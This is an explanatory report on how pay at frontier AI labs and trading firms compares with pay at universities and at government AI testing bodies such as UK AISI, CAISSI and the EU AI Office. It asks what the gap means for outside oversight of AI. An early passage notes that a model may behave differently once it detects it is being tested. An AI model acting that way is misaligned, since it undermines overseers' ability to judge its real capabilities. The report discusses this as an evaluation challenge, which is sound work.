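# Where Top AI Engineers Work and Who Is Left to Oversee AI

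## Who builds frontier AI and who checks it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They are trained by a small number of companies, usually called frontier labs, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside organisations try to check the labs' work by testing what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a power company's network or make a chemical weapon, and by judging whether the lab's safety claims hold up. These overseers include regulators, government testing institutes and private non-profit groups, each of which does some of this work.

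Judging whether a frontier model is safe takes many of the same skills as building one. A careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless, so a tester has to draw out the model's best performance. That can mean writing software tools for it, running it for days on one task or training it further. If the model still does poorly, the tester has to work out whether it lacks the ability, the test was badly designed or the model behaved differently because it detected the test. People who can do this well can also get jobs at frontier labs, which pay far more than governments or charities.

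Governments differ on how much outside checking they want. Britain's minister for AI, Narayan, told Parliament in October that the state could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A month earlier, President Trump had asked the leading US companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Taylor, who set up the US government's current testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that capabilities are growing quickly but the capacity to check them is not. He proposes public, standardised testing tools. Good tools might make up for some of the shortage of people to do the checking.

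### The employers

Frontier labs employ researchers who look for better training methods, engineers who keep thousands of chips working together, and safety staff who test their lab's models and write up the results. Safety staff do much the same job as outside overseers, but they have better access to the models and a stake in the company.

Quantitative trading firms, such as Jane Street and Citadel Securities, use mathematical models and fast software to buy and sell securities. They do not check frontier models, but they recruit from the same mathematics, physics and computer science courses as the frontier labs, and did so before the labs existed. If the labs cut pay, a government recruiter would still have to compete with the trading firms.

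Universities train most of the field's researchers and keep some of them as professors. Professors can choose what they study and publish their results, which some people value more than a higher salary. However, few universities have the computing power to train anything close to a frontier model.

The overseers are government bodies and independent evaluators. Government bodies offer staff a public purpose and, sometimes, access to secrets. Independent evaluators are non-governmental organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that test frontier models or review a lab's safety case. Although they are outside the labs, they often need a lab's permission to do this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) identifies this weak point of private evaluation, but it goes too far in claiming that safety claims rest entirely on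 the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies picked. Government institutes test models as well.

People move between these employers. The UK institute's chief scientist and research director in mid-2026 had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

### Three government bodies and their powers

The United States has CAISSI, a small testing body inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It changed its name again after an order of 29 September 2026 under which, according to the US Department of Commerce, the executive branch replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre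 makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate gives it no power to demand a model or stop a release. The centre must also represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an odd duty to combine with impartial testing.

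A separate, classified process runs alongside CAISSI. An executive order of June 2026 directs national security agencies to measure the hacking abilities of new models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers to hand over those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The paper objects that one official writes and grades the test, with no outside expert placed to catch a mistake. Participation is voluntary here too. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House settled the details in August but did not immediately explain what it would measure or how it would report results.

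UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation within the British government. It tests leading models before and after release, studies ways to make them safer and advises ministers. It has been the best-known government tester since 2023, but it has no legal power over any lab. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator".

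The EU AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). Member states share the enforcement of the Act as a whole (Marcelin, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, 2026). *Article 92* of the Act lets the office evaluate a model, and a company that refuses access faces a fine. *Article 93* lets the Commission request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw the model.

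The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for this access. The Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access the company gives its own employees. It may also make the company switch off logging to stop it watching the testers. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, based on an initial finding that the company has broken the rules.

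The AI Office may evaluate a model only when the documents it has requested are not enough to determine whether the company complies, or when it is investigating an EU-wide risk. UK AISI tries to do something closer to routine testing of every model before release.

### Voluntary testing and legal enforcement

In voluntary testing, a lab decides whether, when and on what terms to share a model, and what to do if the tester finds something alarming. An overseer with legal powers can demand access and penalise a refusal. The Commons committee pointed out that a lab that cooperates only by choice can still hold back a model until it is on sale, keep quiet about incidents, or do nothing when the public tester disputes its view of a model's safety. The last of these matters most for the value of expertise, because the company may ignore even an excellent evaluation.

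There are some arguments for the voluntary system. UK AISI says its close relations with the labs give it a privileged view of how they develop models, and a company that expects a fine may well volunteer less. It is also unclear whether a mid-sized country can enforce rules against foreign companies. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing in December, arguing that most frontier development happens in the United States and China and that a British law could leave Britain without the technology it needs to defend itself. The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, had called for labs to give independent researchers access before commercial release, and compared the idea to safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

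The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a new regulator with power to compel access. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the group thinks UK AISI already has world-class technical capacity, but that it isn't connected to regulatory action.

Britain may yet gain some powers over AI companies through an amendment that the government tabled to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Much would depend on the secondary legislation that is supposed to follow.

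### The four parts of technical capacity

An overseer's technical capacity is its ability to test a model and judge a lab's claims about it. It has four parts. The first is staff who can design and run tests and interpret the results. The second is access, which ranges from sending queries to a finished model, as any customer can, to inspecting its weights and the lab's internal records. The third is computing power, because a serious evaluation may involve running a large model many thousands of times, and training it further requires even more computation. The fourth is the legal authority to demand access and act on test results.

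Skilled staff and computing power are of little use to an AI overseer without access to the models. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and, by its own account, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Anthropic appeared to comply and did not share its Mythos 5.1 model, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The institute had no legal right to insist on access, so its specialists and computers were useless for that model, and higher salaries would have made no difference.

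The Straits Times reported in October that Washington had dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption in access at 17 days.

The EU's AI Office could lawfully obtain a model's weights and still learn nothing from them. Weights are an enormous file of numbers, and the office would need people with the right skills and machines to use them.

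Pay directly affects only one of the four parts. It may indirectly affect a second, because a lab has more reason to share a model voluntarily with testers who find flaws its own staff missed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute's technical staff "its most critical asset" and note that it attracted them despite paying less than the private sector.

### What "most capable" can mean

The claim that the labs hire the most capable people is hard to test because nobody observes capability directly, so researchers use indirect measures. Capability could mean the ability to improve a model, to find faults in one, or to solve unfamiliar problems in general, and the same person may not be the best at all three.

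Publications and citations are the most common measure of scientists, and they are public and include dates and employers. But frontier labs keep much of their best work secret, so a researcher who joins one can seem less productive just as their work becomes more important. Journals also include little of what good engineers do. Citations take years to build up and are higher for fashionable topics and large teams.

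Results in contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad have the advantage of coming before any employer has set a salary. They measure how well a teenager solved short problems under a time limit. Coaching improves scores, many fine researchers never entered, and choosing a research question worth two years of work takes a different talent.

Test scores cover far more people. Sweden, for example, tested nearly all young men at conscription for decades, so economists can compare their scores with their later careers. But a test that puts the top few per cent of a population into one band cannot distinguish a competent programmer from one of the few hundred people a frontier lab most wants.

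Past pay has the most serious flaw as a measure of ability. Economists often treat high earnings as a sign of ability, reasoning that employers pay for what they value. But if a study measures ability by pay, it will find that higher pay attracts more capable people whether or not that is true. Someone who turned down a trading firm to teach or to work for a regulator counts as less able because of that choice. Researchers can partly correct for this by following the same worker through several employers and separating the part of pay that stays with the worker from the part that depends on the firm. The worker's part still measures earning power, though, which includes negotiating skill and willingness to move to San Francisco. Evidence that measures ability without using pay should therefore count for more, even when the measure is crude.

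### Different skills for building and overseeing

Capability also depends on the job. A frontier lab needs research skill to find better methods and engineering skill to make them work at very large scale. An overseer needs some of both, but it rarely has to train a frontier model from scratch, and it needs a larger share of experts in other fields.

Security is the clearest case. Overseers need skilled hackers to test whether a model can break into a network, and security specialists to protect the model weights they borrow. Weapons risks call for biologists and chemists, some with clearance to see classified material. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, argues that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Labs cannot get that knowledge simply by paying more.

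Policy and legal skill matter most where the overseer has the power to compel companies. When the European Commission demands access to a model, its decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline, and it may set a minimum connection speed. Drafting such a decision requires both legal and machine-learning expertise. The company can then challenge the Commission's findings in writing, so the Commission needs evidence that people who did not run the test will find persuasive.

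An overseer therefore does not have to match every hire a lab makes. The pay gap probably does the most harm when an overseer tries to hire researchers and engineers who can run, modify and probe a frontier model, which is a fairly narrow group. Labs compete less for toxicologists and administrative lawyers, although they do recruit security and policy specialists.

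## What AI companies, trading firms, universities and governments pay

OpenAI's British company recorded an average pay cost of £2.3 million per employee in 2025. UK AISI, which recruits in the same city, advertises £65,000 to £145,000 for research engineers and scientists. The top of that range is about one-sixteenth of OpenAI's average. The gap in what people actually receive is harder to measure, because about two-thirds of OpenAI's figure is shares that staff cannot easily sell, and a few very large awards can pull an average far above what most employees get.

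### The published figures

The best evidence on pay at the labs comes from company accounts and documents for investors. McMurray took the £2.3 million figure in *OpenAI outpaid quant trading firms in London last year* from accounts at Companies House, the UK's public company register. The accounts cover 110 employees, only 34 of whom worked in research and development.

OpenAI's stock-based compensation (pay in shares or options) averaged about $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 staff in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The figure rests on projections for 2025 in which stock pay came to 46.2% of revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The projections fit the audited revenue of $13.07 billion that Zitron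 (2026) later published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, since 46.2% of that is $6.04 billion, or $1.51 million for each of 4,000 people. The stock expense itself remains unconfirmed because Zitron's breakdown of the accounts has no separate line for it.

Anthropic disclosed more because it was about to sell shares to the public. It filed a share prospectus (Form S-1) and published a revised version on 2 November 2026. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report on the filing, gives a headcount of 5,300 and third-quarter personnel costs of just over $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion in stock.

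McMurray also reviewed the British accounts of several trading firms in *Jane Street's UK pay* (2026), *Hudson River Trading paid £820k per head to its UK staff* (2026), *Jump Trading joined the $1m per head club in London* (2026) and *Quiet London quant firm Quadrature paid its staff £4.5m per head*. In *There is one firm that financial services professionals love for pay*, Toulon attributes the figure for Jane Street's worldwide average pay to Bloomberg.

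Government pay is easier to find. The UK's AI Security Institute lists its pay bands in job adverts such as *Expression of Interest- Red Team*. In the United States, the Office of Personnel Management's 2026 pay table caps the General Schedule, the main pay scale for white-collar federal staff, at $197,200, although some agencies have special authority to pay more. University pay varies widely by country, rank and subject. A common American reference point is the National Institutes of Health's minimum for new postdoctoral researchers on its training awards, which was $62,232 in 2025.

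| Employer and group | Year | Pay per person | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all staff | Third quarter of 2026 | $107,000 a month, including shares | Average cost to the company | 杨 |
| OpenAI, all staff | 2025 | $1.5 million, shares only | Average, from projections | Fore |
| OpenAI, UK staff | 2025 | £794,000 in wages plus £1.5 million in shares | Average | McMurray |
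| Jane Street, worldwide | 2025 | $2.7 million | Average | Toulon |
| Jane Street, UK staff | 2025 | $1.9 million (about £1.4 million) | Average, excluding partners | McMurray |
| Citadel Securities, worldwide | 2025 | Over $2 million | Average | McMurray |
| Hudson River Trading, UK staff | 2025 | £820,000 | Average | McMurray |
| Jump Trading, London | 2025 | £809,000 | Average | McMurray |
| Quadrature, London | Year to January 2026 | £4.55 million | Average | McMurray |
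| UK AISI, technical staff | Current advert | £65,000 to £145,000, plus pension | Advertised range | AI Security Institute |
| US federal staff, General Schedule | 2026 | $197,200 | Ceiling | Office of Personnel Management |
| US postdoctoral researcher, first year | 2025 | $62,232 | Minimum stipend | National Institutes of Health |

The table leaves out Meta's 2025 offers, which were far outside the normal range. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages of up to $300 million over four years for researchers at rival labs, some with large upfront cash payments. It also cites a report that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion. He joined Meta a few months later, but that figure is from the offer he refused. Another recruit, whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left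 Meta in September 2026 after one year, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). People who leave normally lose any shares they have not yet earned, so the total value of such a package is a poor guide to what the company paid.

### What Anthropic's monthly figure counts

Kabir gives Anthropic's average cost as $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. The monthly figure matches $1.7 billion divided by 5,300 people and three months.

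*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) misleadingly calls this money wages. The total also includes bonuses, benefits, the company's payroll taxes and, above all, shares, which account for roughly $69,000 a month. The remaining $38,000 or so a month comes to about $450,000 a year. An employee's salary and bonus must total less than that, because it also covers benefits and payroll taxes.

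The headcount is another source of error. Anthropic's workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and the end of September 2026. If 5,300 is the headcount at the end of the quarter, some of those employees had worked for only part of it, so a full quarter's work cost more per person than the published average.

The accounting value of the shares can also differ greatly from what employees eventually get for them. Under US accounting rules, a company generally estimates an award's value on the day it is granted and spreads that cost over the period in which the employee earns the shares. If the share price later doubles, the employee gets twice as much, but the recorded cost stays the same. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).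 Shares received in May may therefore have risen in value by about half by November, but the accounts would not show that gain as extra pay.

Some private companies also make share awards conditional on a stock market listing. When they list, they record several years of the cost of these awards at once, so that quarter's figure is useless as a guide to annual pay.

Comparing Anthropic's cost with a UK AISI salary overstates the gap, because the salary excludes employer pension contributions and taxes. A top-band engineer at the institute earns £145,000 but costs roughly £188,000, including about £22,000 in employer pension contributions and £21,000 in employer National Insurance, the British payroll tax. Anthropic's average cost is about £970,000 at the exchange rate McMurray uses, or around five times as much. The comparison with OpenAI's London office suggests a much larger gap.

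### How averages mislead

A company's average pay is a poor guide to what a particular engineer there earns. In *The top paying tech jobs in London*, McMurray compares Jane Street's average of about £1.4 million with figures that London software engineers reported to Levels.fyi, a website where employees share their pay. Jane Street's engineers reported an average of £252,000, less than a fifth of the company-wide figure.

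Traders probably earn much more than engineers, which would explain part of the difference. But the Levels.fyi sample is small, and it may contain many junior staff or old figures. *Pay for electronic trading graduates is soaring* (McMurray, 2026) points to higher pay, citing anonymous insiders who put first-year packages for graduates starting in 2027 at $850,000 at Jane Street and $1 million at Hudson River Trading. Hudson River Trading did not confirm its figure. An experienced engineer at one of these firms could plausibly earn anything from a few hundred thousand pounds to well over a million, and the public evidence does not show what most of them earn.

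The $1.9 million average for employees also excludes the profits of some of the highest earners. Eight partners, two of them companies, shared $1.86 billion in profit from Jane Street's British business.

Trading firms' pay also varies from year to year because they pay large bonuses when profits are high, and 2025 was an exceptionally good year. Jane Street's British pay bill almost doubled, although the firm also hired more than 100 people. Average pay rose by 55% at Jump Trading's London business and from £2.78 million to £4.55 million at Quadrature. It is fairly optimistic to assume that these payments will continue for four years.

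The labs' averages have similar problems. Two-thirds of OpenAI's British staff worked outside research and development, and the accounts do not show how the money was split between them and the researchers. The £794,000 average wage is also much higher than the salaries in OpenAI's job adverts, which Fore says typically start at just over $200,000 in the United States. Bonuses may explain some of the gap. OpenAI paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, and a few that large would noticeably raise the average in an office of 110 people.

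A candidate can predict an offer from UK AISI far better than one from a lab. The institute has five pay levels, starting at £65,000 to £75,000 and ending at a single salary of £145,000, and it says most offers fall within them.

### Shares, tax and pensions

Employees usually earn their shares in instalments, a process called vesting, which often takes four years. Someone who leaves after two years may receive only half of the award. OpenAI has made its shares vest faster for new staff, partly to compete with rival recruiters. Employees who stay may receive new awards each year, so the first award alone can understate what a long-serving engineer earns.

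Even vested shares provide no cash until staff can sell them. OpenAI's staff must wait for a stock market listing, which the company has pushed back to 2027, or for a private sale that the company arranges. After a listing, a lock-up period usually stops staff from selling for some months. Trading firms mostly pay in cash, although McMurray notes that some hold back part of a bonus to discourage people from leaving.

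Anthropic's listing shows how quickly the value of employees' shares can change before they can sell most of them. On 17 November, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and the next day it set the price at $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). An employee with shares worth $1 million at the offer price had $1.34 million on paper at the open and $1.17 million at the close. Staff could sell only 10% of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

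Tax takes a larger share of high pay than of low pay. In the UK, an employee keeps £53 of each additional £100 earned above £125,140, after income tax and National Insurance. Shares normally count as income when they vest, meaning the employee gets full rights to them, so an employee can owe tax on shares she cannot yet sell. Suppose £100,000 of shares vest and an engineer owes £47,000 in tax. If the price halves before she can sell, she gets £50,000 for the shares and has £3,000 left after tax. Many employers avoid this by keeping back some of the shares to pay the tax.

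Pensions are better in government, but by less than UK AISI's headline contribution of 28.97% suggests, because the institute pays that percentage only on base salary. Technical staff receive much of their pay as a separate technical allowance, which earns no pension contribution. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so the employer contributes about £21,600 a year, or 15% of the full salary. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* lists the same terms for a different technical team. The contribution is also only a rough guide to the pension's value to an employee, because the main civil service scheme promises a retirement income linked to earnings.

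### One engineer with four offers

A hypothetical senior research engineer in London can choose between a frontier lab, a trading firm, UK AISI and a university. She plans to stay for four years and gets no pay rises.

The lab offers £300,000 a year in cash and a single share award worth £2.4 million, which vests in equal parts over the four years. The package is close to Anthropic's average in the third quarter of 2026, after some allowance for benefits and payroll taxes. The share award also falls within the range of $2 million to $4 million that Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave Fortune for share grants to research scientists at a well-funded start-up.

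The trading firm offers £800,000 a year in cash, roughly the average at Hudson River Trading and Jump Trading in London. UK AISI offers its top salary of £145,000. The university offers £70,000, an assumed salary for a senior engineering post rather than a professorship.

In the table below, the lab's share price moves soon after she joins and then stays at its new level. She sells each batch of shares when it vests. The last column deducts UK income tax and employee National Insurance at 2026 rates and ignores pensions.

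| Offer | Four-year total before tax | Four-year total after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Lab, share price doubled | £6.0 million | £3.2 million |
| Lab, share price flat | £3.6 million | £2.0 million |
| Lab, share price halved | £2.4 million | £1.3 million |
| Trading firm | £3.2 million | £1.7 million |
| UK AISI | £580,000 | £355,000 |
| University | £280,000 | £205,000 |

Whether the lab or the trading firm pays more depends on the lab's share price. If the price stays flat, the lab pays £400,000 more before tax, and if it halves, the trading firm pays £800,000 more. A cautious engineer might well prefer the trading firm's cash.

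But even if the lab's shares became worthless, she would receive £1.2 million in cash over the four years, about twice what UK AISI pays. Employer pension contributions would add around £86,000 to the institute's total, not enough to close the gap. A fall in AI share prices would therefore narrow the gap without making a government salary competitive on money alone.

UK AISI would, however, pay her more than twice as much as the university. On these figures, the institute can attract academics with higher pay, but people leaving a lab or a trading firm need another reason to join.

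The trading offer is the least certain part of the example. If Jump Trading's average pay fell back to about £520,000, its level before the 55% rise, the engineer would earn £2.1 million over four years, less than the lab would pay even if its share price halved. If she earned the £252,000 a year that Jane Street's London engineers reported, she would make about £1 million over the same period, still well above UK AISI's £580,000.

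If the engineer spent only two years at UK AISI instead of at the lab, she would give up about £1.5 million before tax if the share price stayed flat and £2.7 million if it doubled.

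## Why the pay gap is so large, and whether higher pay attracts more capable people

Frontier labs can pay many times a government salary partly because one good researcher can improve how a lab uses billions of dollars' worth of computing. Staff also share in the money that investors expect the labs to make. Both reasons could hold even if the labs' employees were not far more capable than people who work elsewhere. Pay in finance also grew faster than in the rest of the economy, and research on that industry is mixed on whether the best-paying employers get the most capable people.

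### How scale multiplies the value of talent

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains how small differences in talent can produce huge differences in earnings. Several mediocre singers are a poor substitute for one excellent singer, and recordings let the excellent one reach millions of listeners at little extra cost. She can take most of the market even if she is only slightly better than the next singer.

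Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, apply this idea to chief executives. In a simple form, their model gives the value that a person adds as:

value = a × T × S^γ

T is the person's talent, defined here as the proportional improvement they make to whatever they direct. S is the dollar value of the resources they direct. The exponent γ (gamma) describes how well talent carries over to a larger operation. If γ is 1, doubling the resources doubles the value of the same talent, but if γ is below 1, the value less than doubles because large operations are harder to improve. The constant a reflects how much talent matters in that kind of work.

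Suppose a researcher finds a way to train models with 1% less computing. If a and γ both equal 1, the discovery is worth $100 million (0.01 × $10 billion) to a lab that spends $10 billion on computing, and $100,000 to a university group that spends $10 million. If γ is 0.8, the discovery is worth about 250 times as much to the lab as to the university group, instead of 1,000 times. Gabaix and Landier's estimates, from chief executives' pay at large US companies between 1992 and 2004, are consistent with a γ of 1. γ may be lower in AI research, where a method that works in a small training run can fail in a large one.

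The lab only has to pay her enough to outbid other employers, not the full $100 million. Suppose a second candidate would save 0.9% of computing instead of 1%, a difference worth $10 million to the lab. If its only rival spends $1 billion on computing, the difference is worth $1 million to the rival, so the lab can hire the better candidate by paying her slightly over $1 million more than the second. If the rival also spends $10 billion, bidding could push that premium close to $10 million.

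Pay therefore depends on the size of an employer's rivals as well as its own size. On Gabaix and Landier's figures, if one company doubles in value while the others stay the same, its chief executive's pay should rise by about a quarter, but if all large companies double in value, pay should double at all of them. The model also allows for contagion, in which a few companies that overpay force the rest to pay more. Meta's very large offers to AI researchers in 2025 may have had this effect on other labs.

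A large pay gap can go with a tiny gap in ability. Gabaix and Landier calculate that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best would raise a company's value by only 0.016%, yet the best earns more than six times as much. They inferred talent from pay and company size rather than measuring it directly, assuming that companies compete for executives and pay them accordingly. The differences in talent could be that small, but the calculation doesn't prove the assumption.

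Organisations that oversee AI can't fund higher pay from the value their staff create, as labs can. Suppose a tester at UK AISI spots a flaw that would have let criminals do $1 billion of damage. Her discovery is worth more to the public than the researcher's 1% saving is to the lab, but it earns the institute no revenue. The institute has to pay her from a budget that ministers set, whereas the lab can pay its researcher out of the $100 million saved.

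Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, tested the model on later years. Average company value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, and chief executives' pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. This fits the model, but pay would also follow company value if boards shared good and bad fortune with their executives.

The model explains pay less well in finance. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) found that chief executives in finance had come to earn 250% more than those in other industries. The model, which takes account of the size of financial companies, explained only about 50 percentage points of that premium.

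### Sharing the profits

Economists use "rents" to mean profits beyond what a company could earn under normal competition. In rent-sharing, employees receive part of these profits. A company may share them to motivate staff whose work is hard to monitor, or because staff expect a fair share. Shareholders may also have too little control over pay to prevent it.

One way to distinguish rent-sharing from payment for talent is to look at who gets the raises. *Since You’re So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2022) used records of the whole Swedish workforce from 1990 to 2017 and found that pay in finance rose relative to pay elsewhere in almost all of the 30 most common finance occupations, including secretaries and doorkeepers. Banks are unlikely to have suddenly needed much more talented doorkeepers, so this pattern suggests rent-sharing.

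Böhm and colleagues then compared each person's pay with the value their employer produced per worker, after allowing for skills and lasting differences between companies. They estimated that rent-sharing could explain up to half of the rise in finance's relative pay. In the United States, rents made up 30% to 50% of the pay gap between finance and the rest of the private sector, according to Philippon and Reshef's 2009 working paper, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry*.

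Rent-sharing is harder to identify at the frontier labs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes revenue per employee at OpenAI and Anthropic as remarkably high, but OpenAI made a large loss in 2025, so it had no profits to share. The value of its employees' shares depends on the profits that investors expect it to make.

Average pay is high at OpenAI's British company, even though most of its staff are not researchers. This is consistent with rent-sharing, but a few very large awards could also explain it. If the labs do pay lawyers and recruiters far more than other employers because their shares have soared, a government that can't match those offers may still find equally good lawyers elsewhere.

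### Accepting less money for preferred work

Some people accept lower pay for work they value, and this willingness gives an overseer its best chance of hiring someone a lab also wants. Economists call the difference in pay a compensating differential, a term that also covers the extra pay people demand for risky or unpleasant work.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) studied biologists who were finishing postdoctoral research and had several job offers. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to offer lower wages. Stern found the same pattern after excluding academic jobs, so low university pay alone did not explain it.

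The result depends on comparing offers made to the same person. Better scientists probably get higher offers overall, and also more offers from employers that let them publish. Comparing different scientists can therefore make it seem that freedom to publish doesn't lower pay. Comparing offers to one scientist removes most of this problem, because the scientist's ability is the same for every offer.

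Stern also points out that publishing can benefit the employer, since scientists who take part in open research may hear of useful discoveries early. An employer might pass some of that benefit on as higher pay, so the difference in wages may understate how much scientists value research.

Universities and some overseers can offer more freedom to publish than a frontier lab. But pay aside, a researcher who wants to run very large experiments will usually find a lab more attractive, and so will one who wants to work with the field's best-known researchers, if many of them have already joined labs.

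Evidence on what frontier researchers want comes largely from journalism rather than surveys. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* (2026) lists computing power, influence over what a lab builds, freedom to work in one's own way, status, ideology, and getting shares before a stock market listing. All are plausible, but a news article can't show how many researchers care about each or how much pay they would give up for it.

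The article also cites an Axios report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission, according to an unnamed source. Online commentators found this funny because Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks and even weaker evidence of why people join Anthropic.

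The worry is still reasonable. A lab that offers high pay, vast computing power and a mission can't tell which of them persuaded a recruit. The Next Web mentions reports that Anthropic's interviewers probe whether candidates fear the technology enough, but a candidate who wants the money has a strong incentive to give the answer Anthropic wants. Turning down a lab to join an overseer is much better evidence of someone's motives, because they give up money to do it.

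The engineer with four offers would give up about £1.6 million after tax over four years by choosing UK AISI over the lab, if the share price stayed flat. Few people would sacrifice that much for more satisfying work. But an overseer may need to persuade only a few dozen people who care unusually strongly about public service or independence, or who already have enough money.

### Whether finance attracted abler people as its pay rose

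Pay in finance has changed enough to allow a test of whether higher pay attracts more capable people. If it does, the ability of finance workers should have risen as their pay grew faster than pay in other fields.

Philippon and Reshef traced US pay and education from 1909 to 2006 using census records, industry accounts and household surveys. Finance workers were highly paid and highly educated until the early 1930s. They lost that position after the government tightened financial regulation, and by 1980 their pay was about average. Their pay and education both rose again as the government deregulated the industry. Finance workers earned about the same as others with similar education until 1990, but by 2006 they earned 50% more on average.

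More education explained only 10 to 15 percentage points of these swings. Finance might still have hired people with abilities that years of schooling do not capture, so Philippon and Reshef also compared the same people's pay in two consecutive years. Between 2001 and 2005, people earned about 6% more when they worked in finance, or about 17% more after correcting for errors in how the survey recorded their industry. Comparing different people with similar characteristics gave a premium of roughly 20%. Much of the premium in the survey data therefore seems to have come from the job rather than the person.

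Some of the 50% premium in finance also compensated workers for risk. Their earnings had become less predictable and more concentrated in later years, and adjusting for this reduced the premium to between 20% and 30%. A similar adjustment would matter at a frontier lab, where staff receive much of their pay in shares.

Böhm and colleagues measured ability better by using Sweden's conscription tests, which men took at 18 or 19, before most had chosen a career. The tests covered logic, verbal and spatial skills and technical understanding, and gave each man a score from 1 to 9. A psychologist also interviewed each man for 25 minutes and scored qualities such as persistence and emotional stability. The researchers estimated similar scores for women from school grades.

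Average pay in Swedish finance rose from 120% of pay in the rest of the private sector in 1990 to about 170% in 2014. Finance workers' test scores stayed more than a third of a standard deviation above average throughout, but they did not improve. About 5% of men in finance had the top cognitive score, compared with 4% of the population, and that ratio barely changed. Among 30-year-olds, many of whom had joined the industry recently, finance's lead in test scores was larger in 1990 than in 2017.

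Böhm and colleagues added emigrants back into the data to check whether the result could be explained by the most talented Swedes having moved to London or New York. The result hardly changed.

The comparison with information technology (IT) counts especially against the idea that the best-paying industry gets the most capable people. In Sweden, IT workers had higher cognitive scores than finance workers. Yet by 2015–17, men in finance earned about 16% more than men in IT with similar scores and experience. In the early 1990s, they had earned slightly less. The share of top-scoring engineering graduates who entered finance rose from about 1% to 3%, but the share who entered IT rose from under 10% to about 20%.

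Célérier and Vallée (2015), in *Returns to Talent and the Finance Wage Premium*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about pay and talent. They used surveys of French engineers from 1983 to 2011, averaging about 30,800 people each. Most French engineering schools choose students through a national competition that includes more than 80 hours of exams over three weeks. The researchers sorted the schools into ten groups by selectivity and used each engineer's group as a measure of talent.

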